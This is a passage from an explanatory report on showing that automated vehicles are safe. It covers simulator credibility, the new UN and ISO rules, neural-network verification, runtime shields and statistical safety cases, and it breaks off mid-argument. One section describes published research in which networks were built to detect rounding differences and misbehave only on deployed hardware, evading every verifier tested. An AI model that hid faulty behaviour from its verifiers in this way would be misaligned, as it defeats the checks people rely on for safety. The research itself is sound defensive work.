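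Ishii examined Autoware in two simulators and got different success rates. Without results from a real car, nobody can tell which simulator is more accurate.

### Simulators learned from recordings

In a traditional simulator, developers write the physics explicitly, so a reviewer can look up the friction coefficient and ask where it came from. Some newer simulators are neural networks trained on recorded drives. They take the last few camera images and the car's next action, and generate the images that should follow. These images can look much more realistic than hand-built graphics, but a reviewer can't look up the friction coefficient because whatever the network has learned about grip is spread across millions of parameters.

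The definitions of conformance still apply because they concern only the simulator's output. For example, an engineer can film a real emergency stop, give the simulator the opening frames and the same commands, and compare how quickly the car ahead grows larger in the real and simulated videos.

Choosing where to make the comparison is harder. Engineers normally test such a network on recordings kept out of its training. But when a recorded driver braked, the recording cannot show what would have happened if the car had kept going, which engineers need to know to test new driving software. Recorded traffic also contains few collisions, so the simulator's error is best known for ordinary driving and least known for the moments before a crash, which safety tests are meant to examine.

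The shared-friction problem can also recur here. If the driving software and the simulator were trained on the same recordings, and those recordings contain no black ice, the simulated ice will behave like wet tarmac and the car will drive over it without extra caution. Only new physical tests, deliberately run in conditions the recordings lack, can reveal the shared error.

### What regulators now ask

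Rules on simulator quality are recent. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, already provided for assessing the results of virtual tools. An annex to a UN regulation on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, divides a simulator's credibility into capability (what it can simulate), accuracy (how well it reproduces measured data), correctness (whether its data and algorithms are sound), usability (what training and management its use requires) and fitness for purpose.

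In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for two much broader texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The two texts are meant to have the same technical requirements, but they belong to different treaties and take effect differently.

Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. It was still a draft in early December 2026. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, it will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, around the end of January 2027. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that prepared the regulation, also expects January, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

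The global regulation is already established. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the negotiations, reports that twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for it on 24 June, with three abstentions. But it binds no manufacturer by itself. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, each signatory is expected to start the process of bringing all or part of it into national law, and a country that decides it cannot do so must give its reasons in writing. (NHTSA is the American road safety agency.)

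Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's documents than on fixed tests with a pass mark. The manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and show that its test environments are credible. UN News (2026) describes the criteria for virtual tools as strict. The most useful paragraph for judging a simulator was added to the global regulation in June. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, it requires the manufacturer to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

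*Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* reports that an earlier draft of the global regulation was more detailed, requiring manufacturers to describe their assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate the error numerically, and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. Its author, London, works for rFpro, which sells simulators and stands to gain from such rules, and the title overstates the legal position. But the requirements closely match the theory of conformance. The error estimate corresponds to ε, the scope is the set of runs for which ε is supposed to hold, and a discrepancy is a possible refutation that the manufacturer has to explain.

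The draft set no minimum accuracy but required quality in proportion to the risk. London thinks this is because accuracy depends so much on a simulator's configuration that comparisons are extremely hard. A universal threshold would make little sense anyway, because a 3-metre error is harmless in a run with a 7-metre margin but ruinous in one with a 1-metre margin. An assessor should ask for the error and the margin together.

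Regulation No. 185 also prevents a manufacturer from relying on simulation alone. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph requiring assessors to verify that "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" (virtual, track and real-world tests) is sufficient. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, takes this to mean that a gap in one kind of test must be justified or closed by another kind. Only some gaps can be closed this way. For example, simulation can test a thousand pedestrian positions that nobody could stage on a track, but it cannot make up for a missing measurement of the tyres.

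Authorities will run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims, and proposed guidance reported by GlobalAutoRegs would let them do this virtually, within the scope and capability of the toolchain. This is a sensible way to check that the manufacturer ran what it claims to have run, but it is a weak check on the physics, because an assessor who reruns the scenario in the manufacturer's simulator also uses the manufacturer's friction coefficient.

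### What a qualified simulator allows one to conclude

The regulations require simulators to be credible but do not specify how to show that they are. In November 2026 the international standards body ISO published ISO/PAS 34506 to fill this gap. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full ISO standard.) According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it qualifies a simulator at three levels: the performance of the simulation environment, the process used to develop it, and the way people use it. The document can support the evidence for Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

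The last two levels are needed because an accurate simulator can be changed or misused. A simulator that matched a car in March may not match it in June if somebody has updated the tyre model without repeating the comparison. Even an accurate simulator gives useless results if the user sets the road to dry for a test about rain.

According to ISO, the document applies to the whole virtual test environment, from tests where everything is a model to tests with a real vehicle in the loop. It covers both *closed-loop* tests, in which the car's actions change what it meets next, and *open-loop* tests, in which they do not. It does not cover the validation of individual simulation models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics, or the evaluation of the driving system. The friction coefficient of 0.41 is part of a vehicle dynamics model, so somebody would still have to check the simulated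 tyres separately, even if the simulator had a sound development process and careful users.

Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British self-driving company that contributed to the document, told Highways News that the company hopes the document will expand to cover the latest advances in simulation methods. Learned simulators would be an obvious addition.

Suppose a manufacturer's simulator is qualified to predict the gap between two cars to within 3 metres, for runs of up to ten seconds on dry tarmac at speeds up to 25 m/s, and track measurements support this. A simulated run within those limits that keeps 7 metres more than the required gap is good evidence that the real car would keep the required gap in the same situation. A margin of 2 metres is within the simulator's error, so the engineer needs a more accurate simulator or a track test. A run in simulated rain is outside the qualified conditions,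 whatever its margin. It may help the engineer choose which wet-road test to do first, but the qualification doesn't make it stronger evidence.

Qualification also doesn't extend the result to runs that nobody simulated. If the required gap was calculated with the wrong braking constant, even a highly accurate simulator will show that the car keeps the gap, though the gap may be too short.

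## What can be proved when part of the system is learned from data?

The safe-distance rule fits on one line, and its proof uses every term in it. A neural network, by contrast, is a formula with thousands or millions of numbers that a training program has adjusted to fit a set of examples. Nobody can tell from inspecting those numbers what the network will do in a new case. How much one can prove about a network depends mostly on what it receives as input.

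Some networks take a few measurements, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead and the speeds of both vehicles, and output a braking command. The equations of motion then determine the network's next inputs, so a tool can analyse the network and the car together. Other networks take camera images. No equation gives the pixels that a camera will record 50 metres behind a lorry at dusk, so a proof needs a substitute for one.

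### Following a network step by step

For a network that receives measured quantities, tools usually calculate which states the car can reach. They start with a set of states, such as every gap from 79 to 100 metres. They find the lowest and highest commands the network can give anywhere in that set and put this range into the equations of motion. This gives a set containing every state the car can be in one step later. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how repeating this calculation gives a "reachable tube", a chain of sets that covers every run up to a chosen time.

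The exact sets are too complicated to calculate, so tools use simpler sets that contain them. If these larger sets include no collision, the car is safe. If one does include a collision, the calculation does not show whether the car can actually reach it.

Some of the excess comes from the network. A common type of artificial neuron outputs a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If the input may lie anywhere between −1 and 3, a tool can bound the output from above by a straight line that rises from 0 to 3 over that range. At an input of 0, the line allows outputs up to 0.75, although the neuron can only output 0.

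Excess also comes from losing track of which command belongs to which state. For example, suppose a car is between 1 and 2 metres to the left of its line, and a network steers it halfway back at every step. After one step it is between 0.5 and 1 metre away. But a tool that treats position and correction as separate ranges pairs any position between 1 and 2 metres with any correction between 0.5 and 1 metre, so it calculates a distance between 0 and 1.5 metres. The width of the calculated range grows by half at every step when it should halve, so after five steps the range is 7.6 metres wide instead of 3 centimetres.

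The shape of the sets matters too. Some tools store each set as an upright box, which has to grow when the set turns. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box 1.41 times as wide. Each further turn applies to the enlarged box, so after eight turns the box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods that combined network bounds with separate tools for the motion often produced large overestimates. Newer tools keep the relation between states and commands as a formula, or cut a set into pieces and analyse each one. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that does both. It calculates boxes first, because they take little compute, and tracks how later states depend on the starting state only where the boxes are too loose for the proof. It can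 also cut a set in the middle of a run. In two tests with the same number of pieces, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting only the starting set.

### What these tools can prove

The competition that compares falsification tools also has a category for systems controlled by neural networks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, report how four tools performed on its 12 benchmarks. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, though tools can handle far larger networks when they analyse a network on its own.

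In one benchmark, a car travels at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind a slightly faster car, which suddenly slows down. A network of five layers with 20 neurons each controls the rear car. For the next five seconds, it must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that it does, in between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. Their proofs did not require anyone to find an invariant, but they cover only one network, a narrow range of starting conditions and five seconds of driving, whereas the proof of the RSS rule covers all speeds, drives of any length and every controller within the envelope.

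The overestimate quickly becomes a problem on harder benchmarks. For a small drone with 12 state variables, the tool CORA completed the proof in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only for a starting range one hundredth as wide in each direction. No tool could prove that a spacecraft keeps to its speed limit while docking. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's calculated set grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the speed limit, which varies with distance in a way their tools handle badly.

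The choice of training method can make a network easier to verify. In a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the usual way, on single input points, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of inputs.

The verification result can also depend on how the model treats time. In one benchmark, a network must bring a pendulum's angle into a certain range and keep it there. Three tools proved this for a network that updates its command 20 times a second while the pendulum moves continuously. The fourth tool, immrax, which models the network as reacting continuously, found a violation. The requirement also fails in a version by Akinwande and colleagues that replaces the pendulum's continuous motion with small jumps. Neither result contradicts the three proofs, because the models differ. An engineer using any of these results has to know which timing the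 real controller follows.

### A racing car in a corridor

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested how useful such a proof is for a physical car. They used a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by LiDAR, a sensor that measures the distance to whatever each of its laser rays hits. LiDAR data is much richer than a speed and a gap, but in a corridor with straight walls an equation can still describe it, using trigonometry to calculate each ray's length from the car's position and heading.

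They trained networks to steer at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second. A car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of the corridor had to stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one right-angled turn. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the verification tool, Verisig, could handle only about 40. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, and the tool must analyse each possibility separately. The network took up only about 10% of the computing time, and most of the rest went on the motion and the rays.

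Of the 12 networks that used 21 rays, Verisig verified seven. Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car ten times with each of the 12, first with most reflective surfaces in the corridor covered and then with them exposed. Their results, regrouped here, are:

| Networks | Runs in each corridor | Safe, surfaces covered | Safe, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified (7) | 70 | 91% | 67% |
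| Not verified (5) | 50 | 90% | 58% |
| Trained with the algorithm TD3 (6) | 60 | 92% | 90% |
| Trained with the algorithm DDPG (6) | 60 | 90% | 37% |

The proofs ruled out coming within 30 centimetres of a wall, yet in the exposed corridor one verified network hit a wall in eight of its ten runs and another did so in all ten. The collisions happened because a sensor ray that strikes a shiny surface can bounce away, which makes it look as if there is no wall in that direction. The verified model assumes that every ray returns the true distance, so the theorem did not cover these runs.

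To check this explanation, the team removed five rays near the turn in simulation. The share of safe runs fell to 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% for four of the networks. In the exposed corridor, the same networks had completed 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of ten runs safely. The results match closely enough to make the explanation convincing, but the team still could not train a network that coped with the missing rays.

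Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the corridor resembles the model. The table does not support this, since unverified networks did just as well in that corridor. A proof may fail only because the overestimate grew too large. In the exposed corridor, the training algorithm mattered far more than whether the network had been verified, but this may not hold elsewhere because the result comes from 12 networks and one corridor.

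### Three substitutes for an equation of sight

A camera poses a larger problem than a few faulty rays because there is no equation for it. Engineers have three main ways to work around this.

Engineers can measure the errors of a network that estimates distance by running it on images for which the true distance is known, then put the distribution of those errors into the model. The model gives a probability of collision that is only as reliable as the sample. It must also describe how errors in successive images are related. If errors are independent and one of more than 2 metres occurs in 1 image out of 100, a car that processes 20 images a second has only a 9% chance of completing a 12-second stop without such an error. Real errors are not independent, since low sun affects hundreds of images in a row. Stops with large errors are therefore rarer than the calculation suggests, but the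 network may be wrong for the whole of such a stop.

Another way is to assume a bound on the network's error and prove safety under it. If the reported gap is never more than 2 metres too long, the following car in the earlier example can keep 58.5 metres instead of 56.5, and the theorem holds for any network that stays within the bound. The proof is as solid as the original one, and the only doubt is whether the bound holds, which test images can refute but not establish.

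The third substitute is a second neural network that generates images. Katz, Corso and colleagues used one in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) to study an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A camera on the wing takes a picture, a network uses it to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle. The aircraft must not stray more than 10 metres from the centreline.

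Katz and colleagues trained a generator to produce a plausible image for any given position and heading. Two more input numbers account for the differences between images taken from the same place. The researchers then connected the generator's output to the input of the controller's network. The combined network takes four numbers instead of an image and returns the estimates, so the step-by-step method applies to it.

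The proof required major simplifications, which *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists. Colour images of 200 by 360 pixels were reduced to greyscale images of 8 by 16, and a smaller network trained to imitate the image generator replaced it. The generator's training images came from a flight simulator. The proof therefore applies only to the smaller network's images, and only data supports the links from that network to the generator, from the generator to the simulator, and from the simulator to a real camera.

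| Substitute | What the proof covers | What rests on data |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error model | The chance of a collision, given the distribution of errors | The distribution, and how errors persist from image to image |
| Assumed error bound | Every run in which the error stays within the bound | Whether it does |
| Image generator | Every run with pictures the generator can produce | Whether the camera's pictures are among them |

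### A better generator, and its price

The two extra inputs in the taxiing study have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which weather or lighting a proof over them covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces them with physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. Its generators are also more faithful. On a standard similarity scale where 1 means identical, their road images scored 0.82 against simulated camera images not used in training, compared with 0.49 for an earlier generator 130 times the size.

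They then tried to verify a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. Cai and colleagues, using an existing generator of grey images, had left 38% of the cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding a crash in each of the other 3,464. More than half of the proofs combined the usual forward calculation with one that works backwards from a collision. The runs last 11.9 seconds, just long enough for the modelled car to roll to a stop without braking, so the time limit does not weaken these results.

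The network is to blame for only some of the crashes. From about 32% of the starting states, no controller could stop the modelled car in time, because it slows by only 7.93 metres per second squared at full braking.

Verifying the grey version took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, for a system with two state variables and images of 32 by 32 pixels. With their own generator of colour images, the researchers decided over 80% of the cells in 550 hours, and almost all of the rest had yet to be analysed. They also had to replace the network that reads the distance, because its design, which used a mechanism called attention, is hard to bound. The replacement was less accurate, with an average error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 for the original. However, the tool could verify 120 cells in about ten hours with the replacement and only 10 with the original.

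Akinwande and colleagues state that the guarantees hold for the system with the generator in it, and that no formal result relates the generator to a camera. The model is conservative in one respect, because it allows the lighting to change freely between images, 20 times a second. This makes the proof harder but does not extend it to images the generator never learned to produce.

### Putting a proved guard around the network

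A designer can also check a network's commands instead of proving the network safe, as VeriPhy's sandbox does for any untrusted controller. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, took this approach with a network that drives on a simulated motorway by choosing to brake, hold speed or accelerate. They proved a single-lane model safe in KeYmaera X and derived a monitor from it.

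Because the network gives every action a score, the monitor can work as a *shield*, replacing a rejected command with the highest-scoring permitted action rather than a fixed fallback. If accelerating scores highest but the monitor permits only the other two actions, the car takes whichever of those scores higher and does not necessarily brake.

The engineer can also use the monitor before the car drives, by proving that the network's choice passes it in every state where the loop invariant is true. The invariant is then still true at the next decision, so checking one step covers a drive of any length, without a chain of sets in which error can accumulate. However, someone must first find the invariant and prove the model, and the check involves products and squares of variables, which most network verifiers cannot handle.

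When Prebet and colleagues tried this, the network failed. The check took 3.6 hours and led to 538 crashes in the simulator's default traffic. The search turned up these crashes, so their number does not measure how often an ordinary drive would end in one. Braking would have prevented the one crash they illustrate. They had trained this network themselves because the networks supplied with the case study did not match its written specification. In the supplied networks, "brake" lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would aim for 15 and speed up.

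The cars also moved differently in the simulator than in the proved model. A strict plant monitor would have switched off the shield in most states, so the researchers kept only a check that the current state satisfies the invariant. That was a sensible way to run the experiment, but without the strict monitor the proof no longer covers what the simulated cars do between decisions.

Even a perfect monitor needs something else to supply the positions and speeds it compares commands with. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) list this as the first of three assumptions behind such proofs. The other two are that the designer knows which actions every vehicle might take and what effect those actions have. A model of a car approaching a stop sign represents the sign's position with a symbol, m, but a real car has to find the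 sign in an image.

Suppose a lorry is standing 70 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. With the usual constants, the safe distance to a stationary object is 81.5 metres, so the monitor triggers braking and the car stops with 20 metres to spare. If the camera software misses the lorry and reports only a moving car 150 metres away, the same monitor allows full acceleration. A wider margin does not help, because an error bound of 2 metres, or even 10, applies only to objects the software has detected.

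Fulton and colleagues built a system that finds objects by comparing the image with stored pictures of them, then applies a proved monitor to their positions. They demonstrated it on an Atari game in which a coyote looks much the same every time. They acknowledge that they have not shown the matching to be reliable, and suggest proving simpler properties of vision instead, such as that an object does not vanish from one image to the next. That would catch a lorry that flickers in and out of view, but not one that the software never detected.

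### When rounding undoes a certificate

All of these proofs use a tool that calculates bounds on a network, and the tool's arithmetic can be wrong in the same way as a controller's. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this is a practical problem for certificates of *robustness*, which guarantee that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the network's answer.

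An image classifier scores each possible answer and picks the highest. If two scores are near 10 and differ by a billionth, a verifier using exact arithmetic may correctly determine which is higher. But 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are about a millionth apart, so the running network may rank the two scores the other way round. Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of images until the verifier could only just certify them. They then searched close to the limit of the certified range and found altered images that the network misclassified, although the certificate ruled out such errors.

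Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be wrong about a deployed network even if it uses interval arithmetic, as VeriPhy does. Interval arithmetic correctly bounds what the network would output in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results, so its output can depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, and 1 if the chip subtracts first. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and misbehave only on the deployed hardware, and every verifier they tested missed the problem.

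Networks built that way are an attack, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. For a braking controller, it is probably enough to bound the rounding error on the actual hardware and require a margin larger than that bound, as HELIX does for its monitor. Networks that calculate with whole numbers avoid the problem if the numbers cannot overflow. In their braking study, Akinwande and colleagues rerun apparent crashes in more precise arithmetic before counting them, which protects against false alarms. Preventing the false proofs that Jia and Rinard describe requires protecting the bounds themselves against rounding error.

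### Safe relative to a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed extending this kind of guarantee to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for three components: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The safe-distance theorem has the same three parts, and its world model describes two cars on a straight road.

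Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that adequate world models are out of reach for the dangers that worry people most. Proving that a newly designed molecule will harm nobody, for example, would require a model of human biology that does not exist. Even a good model would need more detailed measurements of the current state of the world than anyone can collect. The racing car is a small example of this difficulty, since its makers had a good model of the corridor but shiny surfaces made it fail. Leahy and colleagues raise the related problem that nobody knows how to verify that an autonomous system's internal picture of its surroundings is correct.

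Defenders reply that the proposal never required a complete model. Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argued in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the guarantees are relative to a model by design, and that people can apply them to limited tasks. A model can also leave unknowns open, as the RSS model does with the actions of the driver ahead, and a monitor can switch the system to a safe fallback when events depart from the model.

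This means the world model need not be perfect, but caution has drawbacks, as the 695-metre following gap for ice showed. A model that allows for everything its developers are unsure of may permit the AI system to do almost nothing. A fallback also needs time to work. A car has that time when its brakes are slightly weak, but may not when a lorry appears that the camera had missed.

By late 2026 the proposal had advanced furthest where the environment being modelled is a computer, as in the proofs about Signal's code and the 123 open-source libraries. For systems that rely on vision, the closest match is the braking study, whose co-author Clark Barrett also signed the 2024 proposal. The study's world model has about 29,000 parameters and generates images of one obstacle on one simulated road.

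## How can proofs and test results be added up?

A manufacturer that has taken all the steps described so far has a theorem about following distance, a checked simulator and a log of road tests. A regulator wants to know how often the car will have an accident, and the log is the easiest of the three to turn into an estimate of that rate.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that every trial fails with the same probability p, whatever happened in the others. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely such a record becomes, so we can look for the value of p at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

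(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure therefore support the claim that fewer than 3 in 1,000 fail, with 95% confidence. (The 59 simulator comparisons in an earlier example came from the same formula, since 3/59 is about 5%.)

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" here means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

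Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the formula to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to support a claim of a lower rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

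Comparing rates of more common events takes far less driving. Police and insurers receive reports of about 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough for that comparison.

The robotaxi company Waymo has now driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026), a distance that looked out of reach in 2016. Even without a death, 200 million miles would support an upper bound of only 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is still above the human rate. The company's evidence on injuries is stronger. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waymo reports ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers, over 127 million miles.

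### Which miles count

The formula treats each mile as a fresh draw from the same source, so the car must stay the same and the test miles must resemble later use in weather, roads and traffic. Driving 275 million miles on empty desert motorways would provide almost no evidence about safety in cities. Strictly, the mile count also restarts at zero each time the manufacturer changes the driving software, so a company that updates its cars every few weeks would never complete the required miles.

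*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of the old evidence can still be used when the season changes. In its example, a car has driven through winter without a failure and now has to be assessed for summer. Bad combinations of conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under the least favourable beliefs consistent with that confidence, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether the comparison holds.

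### Ten billion simulated miles

A simulator can produce miles much faster than a fleet. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), an interview for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Sifakis responded to an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. Under the formula, 10 billion accident-free miles would support a death rate 36 times lower than that of human drivers. Sifakis, who won the Turing Award for work on automated verification, dismissed the inference as technically baseless. He also advises Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company with its own robotaxi plans, but that does not affect the validity of his argument. The company making the claim would have to tie its simulated miles to real ones, as Sifakis had demanded earlier, and also state the weather, the roads and the vehicle's configuration.

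*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) divides the gap between a failure rate estimated in simulation and one estimated on the road into three parts: chance variation in the simulated runs, chance variation in the road runs, and the simulator's bias. Adding simulated runs reduces only the first part, so it cannot close the gap on its own.

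In their worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but these results give only 83% confidence. If the simulated rate stayed at 2.25%, unlimited simulated runs would raise this to at most 85%, because the 500 road scenarios leave too much uncertainty. The developers have to improve the simulator before it passes. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and find a near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%. That range applies only to the simulator, and the rate on the road could still be 2 percentage points away.

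The best reply from developers accepts most of this. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) argues that a simulator is useless for a safety case if nobody has measured its realism, and proposes a way to measure it. Urtasun's company, Waabi, which develops self-driving lorries, records a real drive, rebuilds it in the simulator with the same traffic, weather and lighting, lets the same software drive, and compares the two paths. This is better than comparing overall rates, which can agree by accident. For example, the software might brake hard equally often in simulation and on the road, but for imaginary pedestrians in one and scraps of tyre in the other.

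Waabi reports a realism score of 99.7%, which is 100% minus the average relative distance between the paths. If a completely wrong path counts as 100% off, a simulator that reproduced 997 drives perfectly and got three completely wrong would get the same score, and those three might be the ones that matter. The drives Urtasun shows are lane changes, merges and a motorway exit. So paired testing provides the link to real driving that Sifakis demands, but an average over ordinary drives cannot replace accident-free miles. Waymo uses its simulations to find rare events before its cars encounter them, and holds that nothing replaces miles driven without a human in the car.

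Deliberately hard scenarios, including those that falsification tools find, can expose faults quickly, but a count of faults is not an accident rate. Suppose a car has one fault, which causes a failure in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary scenarios. A thousand scenarios drawn at random from everyday driving have a 10% chance of exposing it. The same thousand tests could instead be split evenly among 20 categories of driving, with 50 in each. If the fault occurs only in heavy rain at night, which makes up 0.1% of driving, the tests in that category will almost certainly find it. But if it occurs only in ordinary motorway driving, which makes up half of all driving, the 50 motorway tests have a 1% chance of finding it, and random testing would have been the better choice. Zhao and colleagues prove that neither random testing nor testing by category is always better. To get an overall failure rate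 from tests by category, an assessor has to know each category's share of real driving, multiply the category's failure rate by that share, and add up the results.

### Splitting the risk into four parts

A proof can reduce the amount of driving needed, because it limits the ways in which an accident can happen. The safe-distance theorem guarantees that the car will not hit the one ahead if its assumptions hold and the code does what the model allows. If the car has an accident anyway, at least one of four things must be true:

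- a physical assumption failed, as on the wet road;
- the code departed from the model;
- the proof, or a tool behind it, was wrong;
- the accident was of a kind that the proved property does not exclude, such as a collision from the side.

The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. So if P₁ to P₄ are the probabilities, per hour of driving, of an accident of each type,

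P(accident) ≤ P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄

This holds even if the four are related. An accident that belongs to two types gets counted twice, which only makes the bound more cautious.

The numbers below are invented to show how the sum behaves.

| Type of accident | Per 10 million hours (invented) | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| A physical assumption fails | 1.0 | Pessimistic constants, track tests, monitors that compare motion with the model |
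| The code departs from the model | 0.2 | Refinement proofs, verified compilers, monitors that check commands |
| The proof or its tools are wrong | 0.1 | Small proof kernels, independent checkers, people who read the assumptions |
| The property does not exclude it | 3.0 | Proofs of further properties, simulation, road tests |
| Total, at most | 4.3 | |

If a second proof checker reduced the third row to zero, the total would fall from 4.3 to 4.2. The first row would stay at 1.0, because checking an implication more carefully does not change how often its "if" part is true. If a longer following distance halved the first row, the total would fall from 4.3 to 3.8.

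Proving another property can move risk from one row to another. Suppose the manufacturer proves a rule for changing lanes, and this cuts the last row from 3.0 to 2.0. The new proof makes assumptions about drivers in the next lane. Those assumptions sometimes fail, which might add 0.3 to the first row, so the total would fall by 0.7 instead of 1.0. Sifakis also told 肖 that driving involves about 15 kinds of manoeuvre, and that verifying each one is easier than verifying their combinations.

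Splitting the risk helps mainly because some of the parts are much easier to measure than accidents. Suppose the brakes are weaker than assumed in one hour out of 10,000, and a collision happens in one of every 1,000 such hours, which gives the 1.0 in the first row. The manufacturer needs about 30,000 hours without weak braking to support the braking figure, but would need 30 million hours to show directly that such accidents happen less than once in 10 million hours. Leahy and colleagues recommend breaking down a target such as "less than one accident per million hours" because the only way to collect enough accident data is to put unverified systems on the road for a long time.

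The second figure, one collision in 1,000 hours of weak braking, has to come from those hours. Brakes are weakest in the wet, when drivers ahead are also more likely to stop suddenly, so a figure from dry days would be too low. Simulation can help if somebody has checked the simulator in wet conditions. The chances of error also add up, so if each of the four rows is a 95% bound, confidence in the total is only 80%.

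### One tested channel and one that may be perfect

A proof is either right or wrong and stays that way, whereas brakes may grip on one road and slip on the next. This difference simplifies the arithmetic of combining proofs with test results, and Littlewood and Rushby (2012) built a method on it in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*.

Their starting point was the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults.

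If two ordinary channels each fail on one demand in 1,000, multiplying the rates does not justify a claim that the pair fails on only one in a million. Experiments have shown that the channels don't fail independently, even when separate teams build them, because some demands are difficult for everybody. If both channels fail on exactly the same demands, the pair is no better than either one alone.

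Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking something different about the second channel. Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand, and let p_B be the probability that channel B is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument then has three steps:

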